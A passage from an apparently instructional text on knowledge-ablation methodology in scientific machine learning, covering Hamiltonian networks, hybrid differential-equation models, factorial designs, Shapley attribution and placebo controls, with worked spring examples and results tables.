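Greydanus and colleagues compared this design with a baseline of the same depth and width that output $q'$ and $p'$ directly. In knowledge ablation terms, the baseline is the version without the knowledge. They tested both on a frictionless spring, an ideal pendulum, a real pendulum, two orbiting bodies and images of a pendulum.

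The baseline and the Hamiltonian network fitted individual test points for the spring about equally well, with losses of 0.037 and 0.036. In long forecasts, small errors accumulated in the baseline's predictions until the energy drifted, giving a mean squared error in energy of 0.17, compared with 0.00038 for the Hamiltonian network. For the orbiting bodies, the Hamiltonian network's test loss was also about ten times lower than the baseline's.

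The real pendulum had a little friction, so it did not quite conserve energy. The Hamiltonian network had a higher test loss than the baseline network on this data, 0.0060 against 0.0022, although its energy error was still lower. The data came from a single recording, with the last fifth held out for testing. Greydanus and colleagues describe friction as a fundamental limitation of the design.

The spring in oil shows what the false assumption does. For any $H$, the sum $\partial q'/\partial q + \partial p'/\partial p$ is zero, because the two terms are the same mixed derivative with opposite signs. With a mass of 1, the true equations give $-c$ for this sum, so no $H$ can produce them. If the training states are spread evenly in all directions around $q = v = 0$, the best fit is

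$$q' = v + \tfrac{c}{2}\,q, \qquad v' = -kq - \tfrac{c}{2}\,v.$$

The network captures only half the friction correctly, and the rest of the error spreads into the first equation, which only defined velocity. Someone who examined only this network might conclude that networks have difficulty learning what velocity is. The researcher can fix the design by adding a separate friction term, giving $p' = -\partial H/\partial q - c\,\partial H/\partial p$. Then $H' = -c\,(\partial H/\partial p)^2$, so for positive $c$ the energy can never rise, again by construction.

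Greydanus and colleagues found that the quantity their networks conserved closely resembled the true energy. A Hamiltonian network that fits the motion has to produce this result, because training fits the slopes of $H$, and a function with the same slopes as the energy equals the energy up to an added constant. The comparison also changes several parts of the design at once, so finding the source of the advantage requires removing them separately.

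### Known terms and a learned remainder

A researcher who knows only part of an equation can write that part down and let a network learn the rest. In a neural differential equation, the network outputs rates of change, and a solver turns them into a trajectory for the loss to compare with the data. Rackauckas, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Differential Equations for Scientific Machine Learning*, generalised this to equations in which a network supplies all or only some of the terms. If the researcher knows about the spring but not the oil, the model is

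$$q' = v, \qquad v' = -kq + N(q, v),$$

where the network $N$ is the remainder. Ideally, training turns it into $-cv$. Removing the term $-kq$ leaves $v' = N(q, v)$, and removing the first equation as well leaves an ordinary neural differential equation. Even that version has some built-in structure, since it assumes that time is continuous and that the current state determines the rates of change.

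In the hybrid model, the second variable is the velocity by construction and $k$ is a labelled number, so neither can count as learned. The hybrid is also smaller because its network needs one output instead of two. With 32 activations, the network has 129 adjustable numbers instead of 162.

Larger differences in size can outweigh the effect of prior knowledge. Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto (2026), in *Identifiability-aware neural ordinary differential equations for parsimonious and reliable dynamic modelling*, fitted two neural differential equations to the same swing of a damped oscillator with cubic forces, without supplying any of its equations. On a new starting state, the network with 1,362 parameters had errors of about 12% and 14% in the two state variables, while the network with 32 parameters had about 4%. The fitting procedures also differed, so size may not explain the whole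 gap. Still, a small hybrid could beat a large unaided network by this much even if its known equation didn't help.

If the researcher fixes $k$ at 4, the known term $-4q$ changes where training starts. It also affects predictions far from the data, where the model keeps the spring's pull if the output of $N$ is small. The term does not enlarge the set of laws that the model can express, because a flexible $N$ could learn $-4q$ itself.

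### How the remainder can absorb the known term

If training also has to find $k$, the remainder $N$ can compensate for any error in $k$, as in the earlier example with unknown friction. For instance, $k = 0$ and $N = -4q - cv$ fit perfectly, even though the "known" term is then zero.

Loman, Browning and Baker (2026), in *Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models*, use a similar oscillator, $v' = f(q) - kq - cv$, to illustrate a general proof that an unknown function can absorb a term with a free coefficient if the term depends only on the function's own inputs and the coefficient appears nowhere else. Here $f$ can absorb $-kq$ but not $-cv$, since velocity is not an input to $f$. They also show that in some cases a hybrid model is equivalent to a neural differential equation and contributes no knowledge. Removing the known term from such a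 model would remove no knowledge, and a researcher who saw no change might wrongly conclude that the unaided network had learned the term.

Rackauckas and colleagues' own example has this problem in one of its equations. They model a prey population $x$ and a predator population $y$ by

$$x' = \alpha x + U_1(x, y), \qquad y' = -\theta y + U_2(x, y),$$

with $\alpha$ known and $\theta$ fitted. The data can determine $U_1$, but $U_2$ can absorb any change in $\theta$. They did recover the correct equations in the end, by searching for a short formula that matched the trained networks. A preference for short formulas is an additional assumption.

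Yin, Le Guen and colleagues (2020), in *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting*, address the problem by choosing the smallest remainder that still fits the data:

$$\min \lVert N\rVert \quad \text{subject to the model reproducing the training trajectories.}$$

Under fairly mild conditions, this gives a unique split, but not necessarily the true one. Take the spring with $k = 4$ and $c = 0.4$, released from rest at $q = 1$ and followed until it stops. A model with stiffness $k$ needs the remainder $N = (k - 4)q - 0.4v$. Over the whole swing, the time integral of $q^2$ is 1.3 and that of $qv$ is $-0.5$, so the remainder is smallest when

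$$k = 4 + 0.4 \times \frac{-0.5}{1.3} \approx 3.85.$$

The estimate is too low because position and velocity are correlated during the decay, which lets the stiffness term account for a little of the friction. Without this correlation in the training data, the method would recover 4 exactly.

A small remainder can also overlap with the known part when an algorithm selects the known terms from a long list. Such algorithms often shrink all coefficients to remove unnecessary terms. *OrthoReg* (Richter and Kilbertus, 2026) analyses a law with two terms whose true coefficients are both 1. With moderate penalties (0.2 on the coefficients and 1 on the remainder), its formula gives fitted coefficients of 0.8 and a remainder that contains another 0.1 of each term. The method therefore penalises overlap between the remainder and every term on the list.

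On a damped pendulum with three forces missing from the list, this penalty raised the score for selecting the right terms from 0.61 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect. The error in predicted rates of change on the hardest test fell by more than a factor of 100, but the error in forecasts under familiar conditions rose about twelvefold. The penalty doesn't guarantee correct constants either. For the single swing above, zero overlap between $N$ and $q$ again gives $k = 3.85$. *APIC* (2026) also reports that this kind of penalty can make estimates of physical parameters less accurate.

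*Structural Constraints for Physics-augmented Learning* (2024) proposes a stricter remedy, which is to prevent the remainder from absorbing the known physics by choosing one that cannot approximate it. For the spring, the researcher could use $N(v)$ instead of $N(q, v)$, since a function of velocity alone cannot approximate $-kq$. This also supplies the knowledge that the missing force does not depend on position, which the researcher has to report.

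More varied data can help identify the remainder, the part left for the network to learn, when the data determine it in principle. When Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto supplied one of their oscillator's two equations, the widest confidence interval for a fitted parameter fell from 881% with one release to 278% with two, for the same amount of data. Loman and Baker fit the same model 100 to 200 times from different random starts and compare the learned functions. If functions that fit equally well differ widely, the data do not determine the remainder, but even if they agree, there may still be other functions that fit equally well and that training never reaches.

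### The same knowledge by different routes

*Separable Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (Khoo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests three ways of giving Hamiltonian networks the same fact, that the energy $H$ is the sum of a term that depends only on position and a term that depends only on momentum. The first constructs extra examples by recombining existing ones, the second penalises any mixing of position and momentum in $H$, and the third splits the network into two separate parts. The networks had nearly equal numbers of parameters (337 and 332 for the pendulum), and the experiments covered five systems with 20 seeds each.

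All three versions improved on the plain Hamiltonian network. The extra examples helped most, probably because they also covered more of the possible states. The split network generally did better than the penalty, and adding the penalty to it changed nothing because it already cannot mix position and momentum. Only the split networks have separate outputs for kinetic and potential energy, so Khoo and colleagues had no baseline for those outputs.

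The recombined examples would be wrong for a spring in oil, because friction depends on velocity. Combining the position from one state with the velocity from another gives an acceleration label that is off by $c(v_1 - v_2)$.

Yin and colleagues' experiments with a damped pendulum show how much the way of supplying prior knowledge can matter. They supplied the pendulum's equation with and without the friction term, and left the constants to be fitted in both cases. The table gives the logarithm of the forecast error, so lower is better. A neural differential equation given no physics scored −2.84.

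| How the equation entered | Without friction | With friction |
|---|---|---|
| Equation alone, no network | −0.14 | −8.28 |
| Penalty in the loss | −3.10 | −3.14 |
| Built-in equation with a small learned remainder | −7.86 | −8.31 |

Without a network, nothing replaces the missing friction, and the forecasts fail. With a learned remainder, the network makes up for most of the loss. The penalty version also hardly changes, but its forecasts are poor with or without friction, so this is weak evidence that the network learned friction from the data. Interpreting the size of an ablation's effect therefore requires knowing how the prior knowledge was supplied and how accurate each version was.

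| Entry point | What the researcher supplies | Ablated version | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra inputs | $k$, $c$ or the acceleration | Input deleted or held constant | Ease of training; network size if deleted |
| Extra targets | Energy labels | Output deleted, or $\mu = 0$ | Fewer labels for the shared activations |
| Extra examples | States and outcomes computed from the equation | Original examples only | Coverage of the test conditions |
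| Loss penalty | Residuals of the equation | $\lambda = 0$ | General regularisation and tuning |
| Architecture | A symmetry, or motion derived from $H$ | Ordinary network of matched size | Different capacity and ease of training |
| Known terms with a learned remainder | $q' = v$ and $-kq$ | Network supplies all the rates | Absorption by the remainder; network size |

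## Choosing which knowledge to remove

Comparing a Hamiltonian network with an ordinary one can show that the built-in knowledge helped, but not which part of it helped. Blough proposed training a network for every combination of the known equations. This is practical for two or three pieces of knowledge, but with a longer list the researcher has to decide which combinations to leave out.

### The full design and its cost

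Each piece of knowledge is either present or absent, so $n$ pieces give $2^n$ combinations. Each combination is called an arm, and the complete set is called a full factorial design. Researchers must train each arm with several seeds because results vary between training runs. With five seeds per arm, five pieces require $2^5 \times 5 = 160$ networks, and a sixth piece doubles that to 320.

The course module *Doing less* counts 32 numbers that the researcher can estimate from the 32 arms. One is the baseline and five are the effects of single pieces. The rest are interactions, which measure how much the effect of one piece depends on which others are present: ten between pairs, ten among triples, five among groups of four, and one among all five. So half of the numbers describe interactions among three or more pieces, which are usually small and hard to interpret.

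A fractional design trains only some of the arms. With five pieces, the researcher could keep the 16 arms that contain none, two or four of them, which takes 80 runs. The drawback is aliasing, which means that some effects become impossible to tell apart. In this half of the design, the effect of each piece mixes with the interaction among the other four, and each pair's interaction mixes with that of the remaining three. This matters little if the interactions among three or four pieces are negligible. The other 16 arms would also take 80 runs, but they leave out the network with no injected knowledge, which is the one the researcher wants to understand.

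Cutting further is riskier. A quarter of the five-piece design needs only 40 runs, but it mixes the effect of each piece with interactions between pairs of pieces. Rocke (2025) gives the extreme case in *Fractional Factorial Designs*, a chemical experiment in which the hotter runs always have less catalyst, so no analysis can separate the two effects.

Training only some of the arms can mislead, as a smaller invented case shows. Suppose that piece A does nothing, while B and C help only together. The error is 0.40 when both B and C are present and 1.00 otherwise. The researcher trains four of the eight arms: A only, B only, C only, and all three. The two arms without A have an average error of 1.00 and the two with A have an average of 0.70, so A seems to reduce the error by 0.30. Training all eight arms would show that A has no effect.

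*Which Mathematical Context Supports Target-Aligned Conjecture Generation?* (2026) uses a different shortcut. The study gave a language model six kinds of context for writing mathematical conjectures and tested 13 of the 64 possible combinations: the full set, six sets with one kind missing, and six with only one kind present. For knowledge ablation, the researcher would add an arm with no knowledge, so five pieces would need 12 arms, or 60 runs with five seeds per arm. This design shows what each piece contributes alone and alongside all the others, but if those two values differ, it does not show which other piece is responsible.

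### A worked example with two pieces

Suppose piece A is the spring's pull, $-kq$, and piece B is the rule that energy never rises. The errors in this table are invented.

| Knowledge supplied | Forecast error |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| A only | 0.30 |
| B only | 0.90 |
| A and B | 0.25 |

Alone, A reduces the error by 0.70 and B reduces it by 0.10. If the benefits simply added up, the two together would leave an error of 0.20. The interaction is the difference between the actual error and that prediction:

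$$E_{AB} - E_A - E_B + E_{\text{none}} = 0.25 - 0.30 - 0.90 + 1.00 = 0.05.$$

Because lower error is better, the positive sign means that A and B partly overlap. But this conclusion depends on the scale. A multiplies the error by 0.30 and B multiplies it by 0.90, so together they would leave an error of 0.27 if they acted independently. The actual error is slightly lower, at 0.25, so on a logarithmic scale A and B reinforce each other. The researcher should therefore choose the scale before seeing the results.

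*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes two common patterns of ablation: removing one component at a time from the full system, and adding components one by one to a baseline. In the second, the credit each component gets depends on the order. If A is added first, A gets 0.70 and B gets 0.05. If B is added first, B gets 0.10 and A gets 0.65.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, averages over the possible orders:

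$$\phi_A = \frac{0.70 + 0.65}{2} = 0.675, \qquad \phi_B = \frac{0.10 + 0.05}{2} = 0.075.$$

The shares add up to 0.75, the whole reduction in error from 1.00 to 0.25.

Yang and Ren (2020), in *A Quantitative Perspective on Values of Domain Knowledge for Machine Learning*, applied this method to injected knowledge. If $V(S)$ is the improvement from a set $S$ of pieces, the share of piece $i$ among $n$ pieces is

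$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \text{ without } i} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}.$$

An exact calculation needs every arm of the full design. Yang and Ren suggest sampling random orders when that takes too much compute. Five pieces have 120 possible orders but only 32 arms, so sampling is mainly useful for longer lists. They also suggest training each network for less time, but in knowledge ablation this could make a rule that the unaided network would have learned a little later look like one it cannot learn.

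Researchers also use Shapley values to explain a single trained network by dividing its prediction among its inputs. *Machine Learning of Vertical Fluxes by Unresolved Midlatitude Mesoscale Processes* (2026) distinguishes this use from ablation with retraining.

### When one piece can replace another

In the invented example, removing A from the full set raises the error by 0.65 and removing B raises it by 0.05. These increases are close to the Shapley shares of A and B, but the two measures can differ sharply when pieces duplicate each other. For a frictionless spring with a mass of 1, the stiffness $k$ and the natural frequency $\omega = \sqrt{k}$ carry the same information. If a network receives both, removing either one should barely raise its error, even if removing both ruins its forecasts, so a researcher who removed only one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

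The value of one piece of knowledge can also depend on another. If stiffness and mass both vary and the network sees only the current position and velocity, an exact forecast requires $k/m$, which can't be calculated from either one alone. Adding them one at a time then understates their value, and removing each in turn counts much of the same benefit twice.

Yang and Ren's results show how large the discrepancy can be. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits from 100 labelled images and many unlabelled ones, with penalties for violating three pieces of knowledge. The first was that each image has exactly one correct label. The other two specified, for each unlabelled image, whether its digit was between 0 and 3 and whether it was between 0 and 6. They trained a network with each of the eight combinations of these pieces, and accuracy rose from 83.7% with none to 97.8% with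 all three. The table gives the gain credited to each piece in percentage points, calculated from their accuracies.

| Knowledge | Added alone | Removed from the full set | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct label | 3.5 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| Whether the digit is 0–3 | 8.5 | 0.9 | 4.4 |
| Whether the digit is 0–6 | 12.8 | 3.8 | 8.0 |
| Sum before rounding | 24.9 | 5.1 | 14.0 |

The losses from removing one piece at a time account for barely a third of the total gain, because the remaining two pieces make up for most of what is missing. All three methods rank the pieces in the same order here, but this isn't guaranteed. Yang and Ren list only one accuracy per combination, so a difference as small as 0.4 points could be due to chance.

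They then repeated the experiment with wrong information about the 0–6 range for 10% of the unlabelled images. The Shapley share of the 0–6 piece fell from 8.0 to 6.7 points. The share of the 0–3 piece rose from 4.4 to 4.7, although that piece had not changed. A Shapley share therefore depends on the other pieces in the design, and researchers should publish the error of every arm alongside it.

Removing one piece at a time works best when the effect is all or nothing. *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models* (Wang, Priye et al., 2026) credits each ability of its physics models to the component whose removal destroys it. One component can drain energy from the simulated world but never add any. Without it, the model's estimate of the rate of energy loss was off by 99%, so the component was clearly necessary. But if either of two components were enough to produce an ability,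 removing just one would not destroy it, and this rule would credit neither.

### Taking the Hamiltonian network apart

Greydanus and colleagues had credited the success of Hamiltonian networks to the conservation of energy. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, tested that explanation by separating four components of the design:

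- The network predicts rates of change, and a solver turns them into a trajectory.
- Position changes only through velocity, which they call second-order structure.
- The motion conserves the network's own learned energy.
- The motion is symplectic, meaning roughly that a cloud of nearby starting states may stretch and bend but keeps its area in the space of positions and momenta.

The researchers isolated the components with separate comparisons because the components cannot all be varied independently, as a full factorial design with 16 arms would require. On an unrestricted space of positions and momenta, for example, rates of change that satisfy the symplectic condition always come from some energy function, and the motion conserves that energy.

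Gruver and colleagues tested mainly on simulated pendulums that conserve energy exactly. One family consisted of chains of rigid links, with positions given by angles, and the other of weights connected by springs, with positions given in Cartesian coordinates. The test forecasts were 20 times as long as the training trajectories. The researchers scored each forecast by the geometric mean of its relative error over time, so that a few huge errors near the end would not dominate the score. They used five random seeds for the main comparisons.

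To isolate the symplectic component, they added a penalty to a neural differential equation. Let $F$ be its predicted rates of change, $DF$ the table of their derivatives with respect to the state, and $J$ the matrix that swaps positions and momenta with a change of sign. The penalty is

$$\lVert (J\,DF)^{T} - J\,DF \rVert^2.$$

The penalty is zero exactly when the motion is symplectic. For a single block on a spring, it equals $2(\partial q'/\partial q + \partial p'/\partial p)^2$, and the sum in parentheses is always zero in a Hamiltonian network. The penalty thus enforces Hamiltonian structure without making the network output an energy. Even at its best strength, it hardly improved the long forecasts. In some systems, the networks that violated the condition more made better forecasts.

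Energy conservation did not explain the advantage either. The Hamiltonian networks forecast better than plain neural differential equations and also conserved the true energy better. But across systems and seeds, the energy error closely followed the forecast error. Among networks with equally accurate forecasts, the Hamiltonian ones conserved the true energy no better than the others.

Second-order structure made the large difference. Gruver and colleagues trained both kinds of network with and without it, in a small factorial design. Both kinds improved substantially with it, and the neural differential equation with this structure came close to the Hamiltonian network. For the spring, the structure is the first equation, $q' = v$. The original Hamiltonian network did not have it built in. Later versions did, because they separated kinetic from potential energy. Anyone comparing such a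 version with a plain network could easily credit energy conservation for the benefit of second-order structure.

The chain pendulums in angular coordinates were an exception, as the Hamiltonian network kept an advantage there. Gruver and colleagues explain this by the complexity of the function each network has to learn. For a chain, the energy formula is much shorter than the acceleration formulas, so a network that learns the energy has an easier task. The gap vanished for the spring pendulums, whose energy and acceleration formulas are similarly complex. The advantage on chain pendulums comes from the coordinates and would be easy to mistake for a benefit of conservation.

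On two of three additional systems, a magnetic pendulum and a rotor, the plain neural differential equation did best. The researchers suspect that the more structured networks were harder to train on these two systems. Hamiltonian networks also did worse than plain ones on simulated walking and hopping robots, where motors and contact with the ground change the energy. Second-order structure again helped most on these robots.

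### Why the learned energy can differ from the true one

Training fits only the slopes of $\hat H$, the energy function that a Hamiltonian network conserves, and small errors in those slopes can add up to a noticeable error in the energy.

For the frictionless spring with $k = 4$ and a mass of 1, the true energy is $H = \tfrac{1}{2}v^2 + 2q^2$. Suppose the network has learned

$$\hat H = \tfrac{1}{2}v^2 + 2q^2 + 0.1q.$$

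The extra term changes the pull by 0.1, which is 2.5% of the true pull at $q = 1$. If the block starts there at rest, $\hat H$ stays at 2.1. The forecast block therefore swings to $q = -1.05$ before turning back, since $2(1.05)^2 - 0.1(1.05) = 2.1$. Its true energy there is 2.205, which is 10% above the starting value of 2, even though $\hat H$ has not changed.

In this example the error disappears when the block returns. In general, the change in true energy between two states is at most the distance between them times the largest slope error along the straight line between them. A small system that stays near its training data can therefore keep its energy error small indefinitely. A long chain of pendulums has many more states, including some where training has barely constrained the slopes. In the pendulum experiments, the energy errors of both kinds of network grew roughly in proportion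 to time.

*Improving Hamiltonian Learning through Local Energy Decomposition* (Li, Yang and Allen-Blanchette, 2026) identifies a related source of error. Ordinary networks tend to learn smooth functions first, so the learned energy can miss fine detail even though the motion conserves that energy. A conserved quantity also need not be the energy, since any function of the energy, such as its square, is conserved too. *Prediction Is Not Physics* describes the quantity a network learns when rewarded for conservation as at best a partial Hamiltonian.

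### Tests on images, longer forecasts and changed laws

Botev, Jaegle and colleagues (2021), in *Which priors matter?*, had already found that networks with built-in energy did not give the best forecasts when learning from images. They used 17 datasets, including springs, pendulums, molecules, simple games and a camera moving through a room. The main models shared the same image encoder and decoder and differed only in the part that advances the hidden state in time. Each trained on sequences of 65 images. The score was the share of a longer test sequence (256 to 1,000 steps) that passed before the predicted images clearly diverged from the true ones.

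A neural differential equation trained to predict both forwards and backwards in time did best overall, leading on 11 of the 17 datasets for forward prediction and 13 for backward prediction. With two orbiting bodies, the plain neural differential equation stayed accurate for the whole test, while the two models with built-in energy were accurate for about a third of it. The energy models did better on a game of matching pennies, and when they learned a system well, their long forecasts were more consistent.

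In Botev and colleagues' rankings, predicting only the change from the previous state helped more than continuous time or time reversal, the less simple assumptions they concluded were most useful. A model that jumped directly to the next state had an average rank of 5.65 in forward prediction, where 1 is best. Predicting only the change improved the rank to 3.0. Moving from discrete steps to continuous time improved it only to 2.88, and adding backward training improved it to 2.47. These ranks come from the best run of each model, with no measure of variation between seeds, so the evidence for the last two improvements is weak.

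The effect of backward training also varied when the system had friction. It reduced the forward score on a spring from 0.98 to 0.26 but raised the score on a pendulum from 0.16 to 0.30.

The length of the forecasts also matters. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models*, simulated three bodies under gravity and tested forecasts 100 times as long as those in training. After 100 steps, the true energy in a neural differential equation's forecasts had drifted by 0.08 times its starting value, compared with 0.40 times for a symplectic network. By 500 steps, the neural differential equation's drift had reached at least 300 times the starting value, while the symplectic network's drift, though still large, was only 7.1 times after 2,000 steps. Gruver and colleagues' conclusion may therefore hold only for forecasts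 of moderate length. This comparison does not settle the question, because the two networks used different solvers and Wang and colleagues do not list a version with second-order structure alone.

They also tested networks with and without each of two pieces of knowledge, in every combination, and measured two outcomes. The two pieces were the symplectic structure and the fact that the force is proportional to the gravitational constant $G$, which they call factoring. They trained all the networks on ordinary attractive gravity, then in one test made $G$ negative, so the bodies repelled each other.

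| Symplectic | Factored | Energy drift after 2,000 steps | Follows repulsive gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Over 10,000 | No |
| Yes | No | 3.9 | No |
| No | Yes | Over 10,000 | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | 1.7 | Yes |

Each piece of knowledge affected mainly one outcome, which a single overall score would have hidden. However, two of the drifts exceed the largest value displayed, so readers cannot calculate an interaction from the table. The arm with factoring alone also used a different type of network, which passes messages between the bodies. Comparing only the symplectic networks still shows the effect of factoring on the reversed law, and Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in several other kinds of model.

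Factoring also guarantees that the force reverses when $G$ changes sign, whatever the network has learned, so the reversal in the repulsive test is injected knowledge. The test can still show how accurately the network learned the shape of the force.

### How the value of a rule depends on the data

A researcher can also vary the amount of training data. Xu, Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Worth of knowledge in deep learning*, measured how the value of prior knowledge changes with the volume of data and the range over which a network makes estimates. They found three relationships between knowledge and data: dependence, synergy and substitution.

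The spring can illustrate all three. The form of the law, $v' = -kq - cv$, cannot give a forecast if $k$ and $c$ are unknown, so its value depends on having data to fix them. With a few measurements of one swing, there is synergy, because the form and the data together can predict swings of any size, which neither could do alone. With thousands of varied swings, an unaided network may forecast just as well within their range, and the data have become a substitute for the rule. Ablating the rule would then show no effect, although the same ablation with ten swings might show a large one.

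More data can replace a rule only if they cover the situations where the rule matters. Wang and colleagues trained their unfactored symplectic network on increasing numbers of attractive gravity examples. Its error under repulsive gravity rose from 0.76 with 32 trajectories to 2.67 with 512, because the additional examples reinforced the wrong extrapolation. An ordinary network trained on both attractive and repulsive gravity learned to follow the repulsive law, but its long forecasts still diverged.

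In their toy problems, von Rueden and colleagues supplied knowledge as extra examples and varied both the amount of ordinary data and its distance from those examples. They moved the extra examples and the unusual test data up to 3.5 units away from the ordinary data, in steps of 0.25. For each arrangement, they trained a small network with 100 hidden units on six amounts of data, from 10 to 300 examples, and repeated every experiment ten times.

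On ordinary test data, the knowledge helped more the closer it lay to the training data. On unusual test data, it helped only if it lay close to the test data, and it helped most when it was also far from the training data. So the same piece of knowledge can seem valuable or useless depending on the test data. This pattern is less certain to hold for an equation, which has no single location among the data.

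To summarise the effect across amounts of data, von Rueden and colleagues used the area between two learning curves:

$$\Delta = \int_{n_{\min}}^{n_{\max}} \bigl(p_{\text{informed}}(n) - p_{\text{unaided}}(n)\bigr)\,dn,$$

where $p(n)$ is the performance after training on $n$ examples. This avoids choosing one convenient amount of data, but a single area can hide a rule that helps with 10 examples and does harm with 300. The curves themselves are more informative.

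Testing every combination of five pieces of knowledge with five seeds takes 160 runs, and doing so at three amounts of data takes 480. A researcher can start with 30 runs by training only two versions of the network, one with no added knowledge and one with all of it, using five seeds at each amount of data. The researcher can then test every combination at an amount of data where the network without added knowledge has learned something but still makes errors that the knowledge could correct.

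## Control networks and repeated runs

An unaided network is the natural control for an informed one, but the two differ in more than knowledge. Adding an energy output to the spring network, for example, also adds parameters, labels and training signal, any of which could improve the forecasts. Testing whether the energy itself matters requires control networks that have these same extras but receive no information about energy.

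### Matching everything except the knowledge

A capacity control gives the unaided network as many parameters as the informed one, and a compute control gives it as much training. Matching information takes more care. If the network receives $q$ and $v$, and $k$ is fixed, energy is just a formula in its inputs, so the label adds nothing that the inputs lack. If the network receives only the position, the label also reveals the block's speed:

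$$|v| = \sqrt{2E - kq^2}.$$

With $k = 4$, a block at $q = 0.5$ with energy 2 must have a speed of 1.73. The informed network could then forecast better because its labels contained information about speed, even if conservation of energy played no part. An equal-information control gives both networks the velocity as an input.

Placebo knowledge has the same form and size as the real knowledge but no useful content. The simplest version shuffles the energy labels, so that each example gets the energy of another. The best prediction for shuffled labels is the average energy, whatever the input, and once the network outputs that average it has nothing more to learn from them. Real energy labels keep shaping the network for much longer. Another placebo uses a different function of the state, such as $\tfrac{1}{2}v^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}kq^2$, which is as learnable as the energy and isn't conserved,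 but contains information about speed. Since each placebo has its own flaw, it is worth using more than one.

Researchers can also train a control network with deliberately false knowledge to test whether the content of the labels affects what the network learns. For example, they might compute the energy labels with $k = 8$ when the true stiffness is 4. If the forecasts are worse than with correct labels, the content has an effect. If they aren't, either the content is irrelevant or the ordinary examples outweigh it.

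*ORION* (2026), which trains transformers with the exact state of a problem as an extra target, has an unusually complete set of controls. One drops the extra target and trains for 9,000 steps instead of 6,000. The other four keep the architecture, the outputs and every loss term, and change only what the extra target contains:

- pseudorandom values, fixed for each example
- the correct state of a different example
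- states whose parts contradict each other in a quarter of the examples
- the correct state with its entries rearranged, in the same way throughout a run.

The rearranged target contains all the information in the original, so it tests whether the form of the knowledge matters. The answers the network must produce remain correct in all five controls.

### When irrelevant facts help as much as real ones

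Researchers who add facts to language models and recommendation systems learned early how much placebos matter. The facts usually come from a knowledge graph, a database of linked pairs such as "child" and "classroom", joined by "is located at".

In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation* (2020), Raman, Chan and colleagues trained question-answering models with a knowledge graph, froze the models, and then corrupted the graph. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, one model scored 68.0% with the original graph, and a model without a graph scored 62.0%. Replacing the relation in every fact with an implausible one reduced the score only to 67.6%, and so did deleting all but ten of the facts. Most of the six-point gain therefore did not depend on having correct facts at test time. On CommonsenseQA, however, implausible relations lowered the score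 from 57.2% to 52.2%, slightly below the 53.4% of a model without a graph. Raman and colleagues did not retrain the models, so their test resembles knockout and does not show what a model would have learned from false facts.

In *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models with facts about the things each text mentioned, with randomly chosen facts, or with pure noise, using five seeds for each. When classifying the things named in a sentence, the ERNIE model scored 75.33 with relevant facts, 75.37 with random facts and 75.07 with noise. It scored 73.56 without added knowledge, but that figure came from an earlier paper, so the gain of almost two points is not a matched comparison. Fu and colleagues suggest that the models treated complicated facts as noise, which can still help by making the training data more varied. Relevance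 did matter when they switched to a smaller, cleaner collection of concepts. On a task of identifying how two things are related, the score was 87.3 with relevant concepts and 83.4 with random ones.

Later studies found similar results elsewhere. In *KG4RecEval*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested ten recommendation systems on four datasets, replacing increasing shares of the facts, up to all of them, with random ones. Only one system got steadily worse as the share of random facts grew. The others stayed between 87% and 102% of their original scores.

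In *Sparsity is All You Need*, Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025) compared networks whose connections follow known biological pathways with versions that had equally few connections, placed at random. They ran each version 20 times. In all 15 models the random version did at least as well, and in three it did significantly better. In one cancer model, 21 of the 100 most important input features had a known link to tumors when the wiring was biological, compared with 20 when it was random. A researcher who looked only at the biological network could easily have credited its wiring for the tumor-related features.

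*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) gives a more recent example, from language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning. Agents with text prediction as a side task scored 69.3% when the target text was correct, 76.0% when it was shuffled and 73.4% when it consisted of random words unrelated to their environment. These three scores are statistically tied. Extra training without a side task gave only 48.9%, so the benefit came from predicting text, regardless of its content.

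But irrelevant knowledge does not always help. In *DeepGAMI*, a network that predicts disease from genetic data, replacing the real gene networks with random ones lowered accuracy in every classification task tested. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) reports that extra training targets helped robot-control models only if the targets were part of the criterion for success, although each model had only one seed. These results are too mixed to justify a general correction for the placebo effect, so each knowledge ablation needs its own placebo.

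### The angular-momentum experiment

The orbit experiments of Christou and colleagues are a good model because the team tested its main claims against several such controls and published the result for every seed.

Their transformers had about 109 million parameters and trained on 100,000 simulated orbits, receiving only positions. For some of them, a side task was to predict the planet's angular momentum,

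$$L_z = \mu\,(r_x v_y - r_y v_x),$$

where $r$ and $v$ are the planet's position and velocity relative to its star, and $\mu$ depends on the two masses. This quantity stays constant along an orbit. In the test, each transformer received 32 frames from each of 16 unseen systems and forecast the next 128 frames from its own predictions.

The position errors given earlier were averages over three seeds: 1.0755 without the side task (standard deviation 1.6393) and 0.1437 with it (standard deviation 0.0741). The side task reduced the error in all three seeds. The main claim was that supervision with angular momentum improves forecasts.

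Christou and colleagues later added two seeds and a placebo. The placebo target was $s\mu\,(r_x v_x + r_y v_y)$, with $s$ chosen to match the typical size of the angular momentum. It is not conserved, since it is positive while the planet moves away from its star and negative while it approaches. The placebo network had the same extra output and training budget.

| Seed | No side task | Angular momentum | Placebo |
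|---|---|---|---|
| 1337 | 2.968 | 0.215 | 0.082 |
| 1338 | 0.177 | 0.149 | 0.120 |
| 1339 | 0.082 | 0.067 | 0.245 |
| 1340 | 0.150 | 0.126 | 0.403 |
| 1341 | 0.921 | 0.126 | 9.225 |
| Mean | 0.8596 | 0.1366 | 2.0150 |
| Median | 0.177 | 0.126 | 0.245 |

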